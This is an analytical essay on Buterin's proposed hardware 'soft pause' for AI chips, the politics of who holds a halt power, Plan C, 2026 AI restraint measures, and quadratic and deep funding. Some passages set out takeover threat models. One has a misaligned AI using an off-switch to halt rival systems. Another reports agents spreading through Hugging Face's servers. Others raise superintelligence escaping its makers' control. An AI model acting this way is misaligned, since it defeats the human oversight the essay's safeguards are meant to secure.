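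In Petrie's main design, manufacturers hardwire a public key into each chip, so the chips would never run again if every copy of the matching secret key were lost or destroyed. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places. Each backup gives a thief another chance to steal a key, but the thief would need the keys of all three bodies to defeat a halt. An internet outage is easier to handle, because officials could send the signatures by satellite or carry them on a storage device.

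A hacker or a hostile AI might also want to cause a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems. Under Buterin's rule, the AI would only have to disable one of the three bodies to do this. If it ran on old or unlocked hardware, it would keep working while the AI systems that defend hospitals and power grids stopped.

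The soft pause is also slow to take effect, so it is better suited to a danger that people can see coming for weeks. Buterin argued that AI depends heavily on compute, especially in the early versions of a new approach, so cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast-moving fight with a runaway system. But with weekly signatures, people would wait three and a half days on average for the machines to stop, and up to seven. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face caught them with its own AI systems, which a general halt would also have switched off. Hourly signatures would stop an attacker sooner, but a short network failure could then shut everything down.

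### What a halt would cost

Buterin thought that merely having the power would do developers little harm, and a rough calculation supports him. Epoch AI estimates the cost of one of the largest data centers, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. If its chips last five years, and there is a 1% chance each year of a halt that wastes two of those years, the expected loss is about 2% of the investment, or $700 million. That is a large loss, but it wouldn't stop a company from building the site.

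Using the power would be far more disruptive, and the disruption would be greater now than when Buterin wrote. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). Businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI would have to find people to do it, with at most a week's notice. An all-or-nothing rule would shut down a hospital's diagnostic software along with a laboratory's most dangerous experiment. Knowing this, the bodies would be less likely to refuse a signature on uncertain evidence.

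A gentler version could still treat everyone equally. Ansari describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which chips without a valid license drop to 1% of their normal speed instead of stopping. A hospital could use the remaining capacity for its most urgent work. The drawback is that a company with a million chips would still have the computing power of 10,000 chips at full speed.

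Another option is to stop training while letting people use existing models. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment. It would affect most users little, but it would also do little about dangerous agents already running.

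Under a full soft pause, an inspector only has to see that the machines are off. Rules that allow some uses make the inspector's job much harder because they require *workload verification*, which means checking what a data center is computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would distinguish them.

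Software can sometimes tell them apart by measuring power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The owners in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on workloads that imitate something else. This matters because, as Trager (2025) explains in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, an outside inspector has to rely on signals from a system that somebody else controls, while developers checking their own system can examine it freely.

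An inspector could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. This requires a computer that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs might let an owner prove what a machine did without revealing the model. Experts long considered them too slow for work of this size, but Cankaya, a researcher who designs verification systems, has since written that they are closer to practical use than he had thought.

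The field is small but growing. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop attended by about 40 people as the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on checking AI systems from the outside, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### Whether an emergency year is worth a hundred

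Buterin thought a halt would be worth its drawbacks because people in "wartime mode" could easily get as much done in one year as they would in a complacent century. If so, even a one-year halt would be extremely valuable.

Covid vaccines are a good test because they are the kind of defense he had in mind. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, and the previous record was about four. The emergency therefore made development four to ten times faster, with the help of decades of earlier research on messenger RNA.

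Buterin's hundredfold gain is unlikely when part of the work can't be sped up. Suppose a defense normally takes ten years, with nine for funding, permits and meetings and one for a clinical trial. If an emergency eliminated the first nine, the trial would still take a year, so the gain would be tenfold. A hundredfold gain would require a trial of about five weeks. The figure is more plausible for a neglected problem, where a hundred years of complacency might produce almost nothing.

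An emergency effort also doesn't require a halt. Any danger that frightened three international bodies into withholding their signatures would frighten governments into action too, and a halt might make the danger feel less urgent. A halt is useful if defenders need more time than the danger would otherwise allow, but they would lose most of their own AI during that time. Buterin counted AI among the tools that would speed up the work. Computer security would suffer most, because AI now finds flaws that people then repair. Installing air filters in schools and hospitals could continue at full speed, because it depends mainly on factories and electricians.

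## Who would hold the emergency power

Under Buterin's scheme, any one of three international bodies could stop most of the world's AI by withholding a signature. This is a strange proposal from him, because d/acc began with distrust of plans that rely on a few people using great power wisely. In 2023 he also gathered some rough evidence that other people share this distrust.

### The 2023 polls

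Buterin's evidence was a set of nine polls he ran on three platforms about a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely. Respondents chose between a ten-year delay and a monopoly held by a corporation, a government or a multinational body. The delay won every poll, and the consistency surprised him. Jack Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that might end up with such a monopoly.

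The nine results are not independent evidence, even about Buterin's own followers, because the same people could vote in all three polls on a platform, and some may follow him on more than one platform.

Respondents also could not choose licensing, or control shared among many groups. More importantly, the question left out who would enforce the delay. Stopping everyone for ten years requires somebody to catch cheaters, so people who voted for delay may have backed a powerful enforcer without considering it. If Buterin had offered a choice between a monopoly and an international body able to shut down every large data center, the result might have been much closer.

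The polls are still evidence against the multinational consortium that Buterin rejected in 2023, because a multinational body was one of the three monopolists that respondents rejected. They don't show whether the same people would accept the soft pause, in which international bodies could switch AI off but would not own or operate it.

### Why the switch might fit d/acc

The best argument for accepting the emergency power is that a power to stop AI is less dangerous than a power to use it. A would-be dictator who seized control of an AI consortium would have the world's strongest AI. Seizing one of Buterin's three bodies would gain them little, because they could use it only to turn machines off, including those of their own allies, and not to train a model or direct a robot army.

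The scheme also treats everyone alike, because the signatures work on every locked chip or on none. Buterin wrote that if people have to be limited, it is better to limit everyone "on an equal footing".

Buterin also expected the power to fade. He called both liability and the hardware switch "temporary stopgaps", because whatever a supercomputer can do now will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, and his scheme does not cover laptops. Five years is a reasonable rule of thumb. Closing a 10,000-fold gap in that time takes about a sixfold improvement each year, and Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at fixed performance fell at least ninefold a year in every case it measured, though training may take longer to reach laptops.

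### Why it might not

A body that can stop AI can also influence how people use it by threatening to stop it. Any of the three bodies could refuse to sign until governments gave it money, a seat in some negotiation, or new rules about what AI may do.

Defenders of the scheme can reply that such a threat is hard to carry out, because the body's own member countries would lose their hospital software and their companies' AI along with everyone else. This reply works when the members depend heavily on AI, but members with few data centers would lose much less. Some supporters of d/acc might even welcome that, because it would give poorer countries bargaining power. But the switch would then be a tool of ordinary politics, and people might stop believing the bodies when they warned of a real emergency.

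The claim that the power expires is also weaker than it sounds, because only the chips' permission to run expires. A halt continues until all three bodies sign again, so any one of them could prolong it indefinitely. Buterin had one or two years in mind, but nothing in the mechanism enforces that limit. Engineers could build chips that restart without signatures after two years, but owners would then have a reason to tamper with the chip's clock, and the machines would restart even if the danger had not passed.

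Emergency powers have often outlived their emergencies. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal became routine for the one declared over Iran in November 1979, which was still in force more than forty years later. Buterin's scheme requires officials to sign to keep the machines on, so those who act out of habit will leave them running. This protects against a permanent halt, provided the bodies don't become deadlocked.

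The locks, the registry and the inspectors would still be there after a halt, so the machinery could become permanent. Buterin expected the switch to become less effective over time. Once laptops could run the dangerous systems, officials would have to either let the switch become useless or extend it to laptops, which Buterin calls dystopian. They would face this choice just as dangerous AI was about to reach everyone, and I doubt many of them would give up the switch.

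The three bodies would hold the power only as long as nobody could forge their signatures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in early December 2026, American security agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Locked chips might need a similar change while still in use. Whoever could install the new signature rules would then share control of the switch with the three bodies, and Buterin's design does not provide for such a party.

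The last objection is that the great powers will never agree to any of this. Buterin gave it some support in the same 2025 essay, writing that the world was becoming less cooperative and that many powerful actors now openly pursued their own or their tribe's interests. Diplomacy since then has produced little that would help. After Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met Xi Jinping in November 2026, the Canadian account of the talks included a promise of closer cooperation on AI but no mechanism or timetable, according to a summary accompanying EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

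Supporters can answer that equal treatment makes agreement easier. China has little reason to sign a treaty that fixes it in second place, but it might accept a halt that stops American machines in the same week as its own. Agreement may still be unlikely. If negotiations failed, the world would be left without protection, but nobody would gain a switch they could use for tyranny, since the worries about leverage and lasting power arise only if the great powers agree.

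The soft pause is an exception to d/acc, but it respects many of d/acc's values. It still concentrates power, though in a form that is harder to use than a monopoly on AI. It would be easier to defend if the treaty set an end date for any halt and barred governments from extending the locks to consumer devices.

### Racing ahead and then setting the terms

Governments already restrict AI hardware, mostly through export controls. Buterin observed that these restrictions start from the attitude that "we trust our side, but not the other side". He objected to a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that takes this attitude much further. Under this plan, the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to sign a protocol limiting how much AI hardware it may run.

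This plan is appealing because it does not require rivals to trust each other. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" also paired the pressure with an offer to China of a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. But China would have to rely on that promise after losing the ability to enforce it, so it would have good reason to race harder, or to sabotage the American project, before the American lead became decisive.

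Buterin thought the plan could have the flaws of both a race and central control. During the race, both countries would have reason to neglect safety, and afterwards the winner would dictate to the loser. The soft pause would need an agreement before either country had won, which is harder to get but leaves neither able to dictate to the other.

In Plan C, companies hold the lead instead of a country. Alexander (2026) describes it in *Against SURA* as a fallback for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. If the leading companies take misalignment seriously, they stop together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals allows. They spend this time on safety research, helped by almost superintelligent AI, and release a superintelligence they hope is safe just before the rivals catch up. The lead might be six months for one company, or two months for a pair.

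Alexander calls the plan dangerous and prefers a global pause, but he thinks it is hard to find a better plan if there is no pause. He worries that activists are damaging that plan by demanding that careful companies stop and their employees quit, whatever everyone else does. He named the activists' position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".

One weakness of Plan C is that the lead may be tiny. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect following such a plan and will probably have less than a month of lead time to use. Buterin's soft pause would give safety researchers at least twelve times as long. The post also credits Anthropic with advantages it would lose if it withdrew from the race, including influence over policy and better safety practices at some competitors.

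### Buterin's answer to Plan C

Buterin replied to Alexander on 28 November 2026 using a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing, between weapons that favor whoever is right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin considers Plan C a weapon of the second kind, because a lead in AI is just as useful to people with bad aims. He added that in a typical conflict both sides may have good reason to believe they are right. A rule that lets everyone who feels sure of their own goodness race for power will therefore start a race among them.

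EconoTimes reports that Buterin also questioned the plan's assumptions that safety researchers could align a very powerful system, separate what makes it capable from what makes it safe, and keep control of it under pressure from rivals. If several laboratories adopted the plan, each might treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The need to protect a lead would also give each laboratory a reason to keep secrets and would shrink the group it trusted.

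He was no more confident about what would happen after a laboratory won. He argued that the major laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries. EconoTimes notes his concern that most people elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to those gains, which would leave them dependent on the winner's generosity.

Alexander answered on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) reproduces part of his answer. He agrees that a mutual pause is best and that careful companies may fail to arrange one among themselves. But he denies that people who fail to get a fair bargain should surrender. He hates war and would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

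Pace responds with cases in which the defensive project is the threat. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone, no matter who fired them.

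Pace's analogies are closer if the main danger is that a superintelligent AI will escape its makers' control, and Alexander's if it is that the wrong people will control an obedient one. Ukraine's weapons don't become a threat to Ukraine merely because its factories make more of them, but a superintelligent AI might escape however good its makers' intentions were.

The two sides also need to settle whether a careful laboratory's presence makes others hurry, and whether its quitting would make a global pause more likely. In an invented example, superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if a careful laboratory builds it and a 30% chance if a careless one does. If the careful laboratory stays in the race and wins half the time, the overall risk is 25%. If it quits, the risk is 30%, so it should stay. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and adds five percentage points to both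 risks, the risk is 30% either way, and staying gains nothing. If quitting also raised the chance of a global pause by 20 percentage points, and a pause cut the risk to 5%, the risk after quitting would fall to 25%, the same as staying without the added hurry.

Alexander thinks quitting would barely change the chance of a pause, or might even lower it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world should prepare for not getting a pause, but thinks reasonable pressure on companies to stop would probably improve the odds under either plan. This disagreement matters more than the one about ideals, and neither of them has measured the effect.

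### What Buterin would do instead

Buterin's alternatives start with the distributed defenses and open-weight models he already favored. He also supports publishing models for a political reason, which is to make countries less dependent on a few foreign companies. For employees who consider their work too dangerous, he listed public resignation as one option. Less confrontational options are leaving the field quietly or working only on projects that benefit society.

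His most original suggestion is a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no single organization controls all of them. Each country could, for example, run some of the model's layers and pass the intermediate results to the others. Any country could then stop the model by disconnecting its part. This resembles the three signatures, but it would apply to one model at a time, so a halt would not affect every hospital and bank. The arrangement would fail if anyone secretly kept a full copy, and the laboratory that trained the model would have had one at the start.

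Dividing the weights also rules out publishing them, so Buterin needs a rule for deciding which models are safe enough to publish. For now, the gap between open and closed models makes the choice easier. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that open models are not yet capable enough to start improving themselves without human help, and that smaller laboratories lack the compute to use them for this purpose. Governments could therefore stop development at the frontier without banning open models. danielms works for a company that serves open models, but the argument about compute is sound as long as the gap lasts, which won't be long by Buterin's own estimate about laptops.

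### Restraint in 2026

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in "Paths and waystations in AI safety" (2025), uses the term *capability restraint* for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. A developer can restrain itself, several developers can agree on limits, or a government can impose restraint on the unwilling. During 2026 there were examples or proposals of all these kinds, and they differ greatly in who holds the power:

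| Measure | Who decides | Who is bound | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's soft pause | Three international bodies, any of which can start a halt | Owners of locked industrial hardware worldwide | All three bodies sign again |
| Export-control order of June 2026 | The US Commerce Department | Anthropic, for two models | The models returned after 19 days |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | Training is due to begin in January, after at least six weeks |
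| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | The laboratories that agree to them | The same laboratories | Adequate safeguards allow them to pass each limit |
| A global pause ("Plan A") | Governments | AI developers worldwide | Enough progress on safety, or nothing if governments make it permanent |

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This was the only restraint imposed on a company that had not volunteered. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order of the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

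The order shows that a government can stop the release of a model without special chips or a treaty. It also has the faults that Buterin wanted to prevent by design. One department chose which company to restrain, and it could have exempted a favored one. The administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in November 2026, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework." The withdrawal was short, but the government's new influence over releases has lasted longer, as critics of emergency powers would expect.

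Anthropic's voluntary delay does not concentrate power, but it achieves little alone. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it on 30 November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work both continue during the delay. Amodei seems to recognize the limits of acting alone, since his essay also lists five things that AI legislation should include.

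OpenAI's leaders proposed an agreement among laboratories on the same day. The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) that the laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A laboratory could keep its score within the limit while using a different kind of training to make the model more dangerous.

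A better measure would not be enough. The computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping humans in control also needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one (Mowshowitz 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*). Laboratories that agree on a cap may also face legal trouble. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, September 2026). The joint pause in Plan C would be a much clearer agreement than those public statements, so the companies would probably need the government's permission for it.

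A law could bind companies without their agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development. danielms supports this kind of outside pressure, believing that companies will not regulate themselves. But if only the United States paused, Chinese laboratories could keep going, so Alexander's objection to companies that stop unilaterally would apply to the whole country.

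The global pause avoids that problem by including everyone. Alexander's Plan A combines several of the AI Futures Project's plans and would ideally last for decades while researchers worked on alignment or on enhancing human intelligence. Some versions would strengthen the pause so it could continue indefinitely. Plan A is a much larger commitment than Buterin's pause of one or two years, and it would also require controls on ever smaller computers as the technology improved, because limiting data centers alone would not work for that long. Anyone who supports the soft pause because it is short and leaves laptops alone would need a different argument for Plan A.

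## Cryptocurrency as testing ground and source of funds

The 2023 essay presented blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs as leading examples of cyber defense. Buterin also used cryptocurrency as evidence that computer security was better than its reputation. Anyone who broke into people's wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, and although thieves had taken more than he would like, most of the money was still there after a decade.

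By 2025 Buterin acknowledged that much of d/acc, including brain-computer interfaces and protection from disease, is far from what cryptocurrency enthusiasts usually discuss. He still saw four connections between d/acc and cryptocurrency: shared values, a community of early users, tools that work in other fields, and shared needs such as *formal verification*, mathematical proof that software does what it should.

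### A community as well as a tool

The shared values are decentralization, resistance to censorship, and an economy open to anyone. Buterin presents d/acc as an extension of these values to other technologies. They are the weakest connection between cryptocurrency and d/acc, because many people outside cryptocurrency also hold them, and sharing values doesn't by itself develop technologies such as vaccines.

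The early users matter more, because many defenses only work for groups. One air sensor reveals little about a city, and a tool for finding agreement needs people who disagree. Cryptocurrency supporters already gather at conferences and in temporary communities, where they like trying unfinished things together. At Edge City in Chiang Mai, an offshoot of Zuzalu, visitors used an app called Cursive to find interests they had in common. The app relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so people could find a match without publishing everything about themselves. However, such visitors are unusually comfortable with new software and risk, so even if a trial among them shows that a tool works, hospitals and town councils may not want it.

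The 2025 essay illustrates the reusable tools with a story set in 2042. A new disease threatens a city, and a prediction market, where people bet on future events, gives a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. A resident with a weak immune system asks a personal AI where the air is safe. The AI uses readings from thousands of other people's devices, while zero-knowledge proofs and related methods reduce the risk of exposing those people. Some of this technology already existed when Buterin wrote the essay. Many of the largest prediction markets ran on blockchains, and developers had begun to use zero-knowledge proofs to check government identity documents.

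Cryptocurrency projects have good reason to pay for formal verification, secure hardware, and voting systems that withstand manipulation, because a flaw in a blockchain or a wallet can cost users everything they keep there. Hospitals and power grids could use the same tools.

Cryptocurrency's role therefore changed more than it shrank. In 2023 Buterin valued it mainly as a set of defenses. In 2025 he kept those defenses and also wanted the cryptocurrency community to test other inventions and find ways to fund them.

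### Why funding became a topic of its own

In 2023, Nielsen complained that d/acc did not explain who would pay for safety. The 2025 essay has a section on this, in which Buterin argues that the problem is worse for d/acc than for most programs because avoiding points of central control also removes many ways to earn money.

A company can usually charge only for what it can withhold. If a laboratory publishes instructions that let any hospital make its vaccine, as in the 2042 story, hospitals don't have to pay for them. The laboratory could patent the vaccine and sell licenses, but then one organization would decide who gets it, which the open design was supposed to prevent. Some businesses succeed with open-source products, and several Balvi-funded projects are trying to. But Buterin thought this was hard enough that important projects would need continuing support from other sources.

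Without such support, proprietary companies will develop most of these technologies. Buterin observed that these companies already led in vaccines, anti-aging drugs and wristbands that read muscle signals. He worried that the public would not trust products it could not inspect, and that companies would focus on beating each other rather than on having defenses ready in time.

Buterin took seriously the criticism that governments have often used public goods to justify planning the economy and interfering in people's lives. He argued that central planning fails because it gives control to an elite that may abuse it, and because planners fit their decisions to present conditions, which change. His remedy is *credible neutrality*, which means using a mechanism whose rules visibly favor nobody in advance, and letting many people decide within them.

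This is a good answer to who decides, but it doesn't settle who pays. Taxes would bring back the coercion that critics dislike. Voluntary gifts avoid coercion, but each potential donor would still prefer that someone else give.

The other criticism is that public goods funding lacks rigor, with people giving to what sounds good and insiders skilled at social games receiving more than they deserve. Buterin found this harder to answer, and the mechanisms he has worked on show why.

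### Quadratic funding

Buterin developed *quadratic funding* with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl in 2018. Members of the public give to the projects they like, and a central pool adds money according to a formula. If the gifts to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If a hundred people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, so the project receives 100² = $10,000, including $9,900 from the pool. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives 10² = $100 and the pool pays nothing. Donors gave $100 in total in both cases, but the first project receives more because the formula treats broad support as a sign that a project benefits many people.

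People normally give too little because a donor pays the whole cost of a gift but receives only a small part of the benefit. The square roots correct for this. If S is the sum of the square roots, a small extra gift from donor i raises the project's total by S/√cᵢ times the amount of that gift. In the project with a hundred donors, this multiplier is 100, so an extra cent from one of them raises the total by about a dollar.

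Selfish donors will keep giving until another dollar of their own money brings them only a dollar of personal benefit. If donor i gains vᵢ from each extra dollar the project receives, this happens when vᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, or vᵢ = √cᵢ/S. Across all donors, these fractions add up to 1, so the last dollar the project receives is worth a total of one dollar to everyone. This is the economists' condition for funding a public good by the right amount.

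The result assumes that donors know what a project is worth to them and act separately, and that the pool can cover every match. Real pools are limited, so organizers usually shrink all the matches in proportion. Organizers also need to know how many people are giving. If someone splits a gift of c dollars equally among n fake accounts, the project gets (n × √(c/n))² = n × c dollars, so a hundred accounts multiply the total by a hundred.

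Suppose a $10,000 matching pool supports an honest project with a hundred $1 donors, and a cheat gives a fake project $1 from each of a hundred accounts. Both projects qualify for $9,900, so the organizers cut each match to $5,000. The cheat has turned $100 into $5,100, and the honest project has lost $4,900. Blockchains make this easy because anyone can create unlimited accounts for free. Buterin's digital passports could keep out the fake accounts but could not stop real people from agreeing to support each other's projects or from selling their donations.

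Honest donors cause a different problem, since they can give only to projects they have heard of. If ten developers each give $10 to a small piece of software that many applications rely on, it qualifies for a total of $1,000. An application with 400 users who give $1 each qualifies for $160,000, which is 160 times as much, although its donors gave only four times as much. Buterin accepted that quadratic funding tends to become this kind of popularity contest. Projects put a lot of effort into publicity, and software that works out of sight, perhaps maintained by one person, gets nothing.

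Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019. According to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, its first round distributed $38,000 and its fifteenth $4.4 million. The growth shows that people will take part, but donors and projects tired of the two-week campaigns. One alternative is the Protocol Guild, whose members maintain Ethereum's core software. It has distributed more than $30 million to over 190 contributors. Each contributor's share depends on time served, so contributors do not have to campaign.

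Buterin also considered retroactive funding, in which a small group of expert "badge holders" rewards work that has already proved useful. Relying on experts makes funding depend less on a project's popularity but more on friendships with the badge holders.

### Deep funding

*Deep funding* is Buterin's attempt to reward important work that few people notice. It avoids asking anyone how much a project is worth to humanity, because people answer such questions badly. Buterin cited a study in which people would pay about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding compare two projects at a time, and AI models do most of the remaining work:

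1. Organizers choose something to support, such as Ethereum, and map the projects it depends on, the projects those depend on, and so on.
2. Each juror receives a small random sample of pairs, and judges which project in a pair contributed more and by how much.
3. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates the contribution of every project on the map.
4. Organizers test the models against the jurors' answers, and the models that match best determine how to divide the money.

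Suppose jurors decide that project A is worth three times as much as B, and B twice as much as C. The projects' values are then in the ratio 6:2:1, so a $9,000 fund would pay them $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000. A model that output 5:2:1 would be close to the jury's ratios, since it matches the ratio of B to C and puts A at 2.5 times B instead of 3. A model that split the money equally would be wrong by a factor of three on the first pair and two on the second, so it would have little or no influence on the result.

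Real jurors contradict each other. If another juror says A is worth only four times as much as C, no values can fit all three answers. A common solution is to choose values that spread the error evenly among the answers. Here those values are about 4.6 for A, 1.7 for B and 1 for C, and they miss each answer by roughly 14%. They raise C's payment from $1,000 to about $1,230.

Projects can also pass money on to the software they use. Jurors estimate a project's originality, the share of its value that comes from its own work rather than from that software. If A's originality is 70%, it keeps $4,200 of its $6,000 and passes $1,800 to the projects whose software it uses. The programmer in Nebraska can receive money this way without attracting any donors.

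Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes the jurors' work as random spot checks. A model's builder doesn't know which estimates the jury will test, so the builder does best by making all of them accurate. Buterin thought spot checks would let jurors spend a long time on each question and make them harder to corrupt, since each has only a little influence. He compared the AI models to an engine, with humans at the steering wheel.

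Deep funding judges models by how closely they match the jury, however, so the models will also reproduce the jury's biases. If jurors overvalue their friends' projects, the most accurate model will extend that bias to thousands of projects that no juror looked at. Organizers also choose the jurors and the projects, which gives them considerable power over a mechanism designed to avoid central control.

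### What the trials found

A trial on Ethereum's own software divided money among 45 code repositories, where programmers store and develop their projects. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* reports 629 comparisons by about 40 jurors. Organizers used these comparisons to judge a contest between AI models, then divided the money according to the winning model's shares. They had selected 44 of the repositories through their connection with three groups of Ethereum developers, and the 45th was the software that displayed the results. The list may have been sensible, but it does little to answer the complaint about insiders.

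The trial was also too small to show that the AI models were necessary. As few as 44 well-chosen comparisons can link all 45 projects, because each comparison can connect one more project to the rest. If all 629 comparisons concerned these repositories, the jurors supplied about 14 times that minimum, and the organizers could have calculated reasonable shares directly from their answers. AI would be more useful with tens of thousands of projects, where even the minimum is more than a jury can handle.

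Organizers also tested a prediction market, apparently as part of the same trial. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a system in which bots, AI models and human traders bet on how a jury would value each project. The market's prices then set the shares, and the jury needs to judge only some of the projects to decide who wins. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, traders bet more than $10,000. Ten AI model builders received a subsidy to take part, of whom five made a profit and three lost a little. The contest for models drew 30 entries.

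The organizers welcomed this because a market can pay people for good judgment. But five of ten traders profiting with subsidized money is weak evidence that the market rewards skill rather than luck. A market with so little money in it would also be easy to manipulate if large grants depended on it. A project could bet on itself to push up its price, lose a few hundred dollars, and gain thousands in funding.

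In another experiment, 11 models forecast how Gitcoin's 23rd round would distribute $1.5 million in grants. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* gives the best score as 0.016, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would have done. Buterin liked the project and wanted to see a prediction market version. The forecasts could save donors and reviewers time, but they wouldn't help with the popularity problem, because even a perfect forecast would give money to the same popular projects.

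The organizers have since changed how jurors work. Their new tool, described in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, shows jurors which project an AI model would choose, by how much, and why. The developers wanted to give jurors a reference point without telling them what to think. But people tend to move toward a number they have just seen, so jurors may agree with the models partly because a model influenced them. Jurors can also skip comparisons they feel unqualified to make. That makes their answers better informed, but they will probably skip obscure software most often, which is the software deep funding exists to find money for.

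According to *Reforming ETH public goods funding in 2026+*, the idea of paying for dependencies had spread among Ethereum's funders by 2026, although ordinary grants remained common. Buterin had hoped that the cryptocurrency community would perfect these mechanisms on its own projects and then offer them to open science. These trials are still at the first stage, since they divided money among Ethereum's projects and software tools and did not fund any vaccines or air filters.

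Cryptocurrency has paid for such things in a simpler way, by making some of its supporters rich. Balvi's Shiba Inu windfall, for example, required no jury or formula. This money has done good, but it depends on a few people's choices and on volatile prices. Between the publication of Buterin's 2025 essay and early December 2026, the price of ether fell by more than half, to about $1,450, and so did the amount of research that a fund holding its money in ether could pay for.

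### Attacks on the mathematics

Buterin's argument about common security needs faced a harder test in 2026, when AI began to find weaknesses in cryptography itself. A thief can sometimes get into a wallet through a software bug, which programmers can fix. But if the underlying mathematics fails, every program that relies on it becomes unsafe, however well written.

A cryptographic system with 128 bits of security should take an attacker about 2^128 steps to break. "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become an American standard. One researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Halving 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

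Claude found this attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing, after experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding it. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (September 2026). Nobody had put HAWK into use, so nobody lost money, and the review process worked as it should. But the attack shows that a system designed to resist quantum computers can still be vulnerable to ordinary ones.

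In December the danger reached systems that people use. On December 2, American security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some existing cryptography, but did not say which. The same day, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that AI could expose weaknesses in blockchains within months. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reports that Drake proposed replacing three of Ethereum's main cryptographic methods, including ECDSA, the signature method that protects ordinary wallets.

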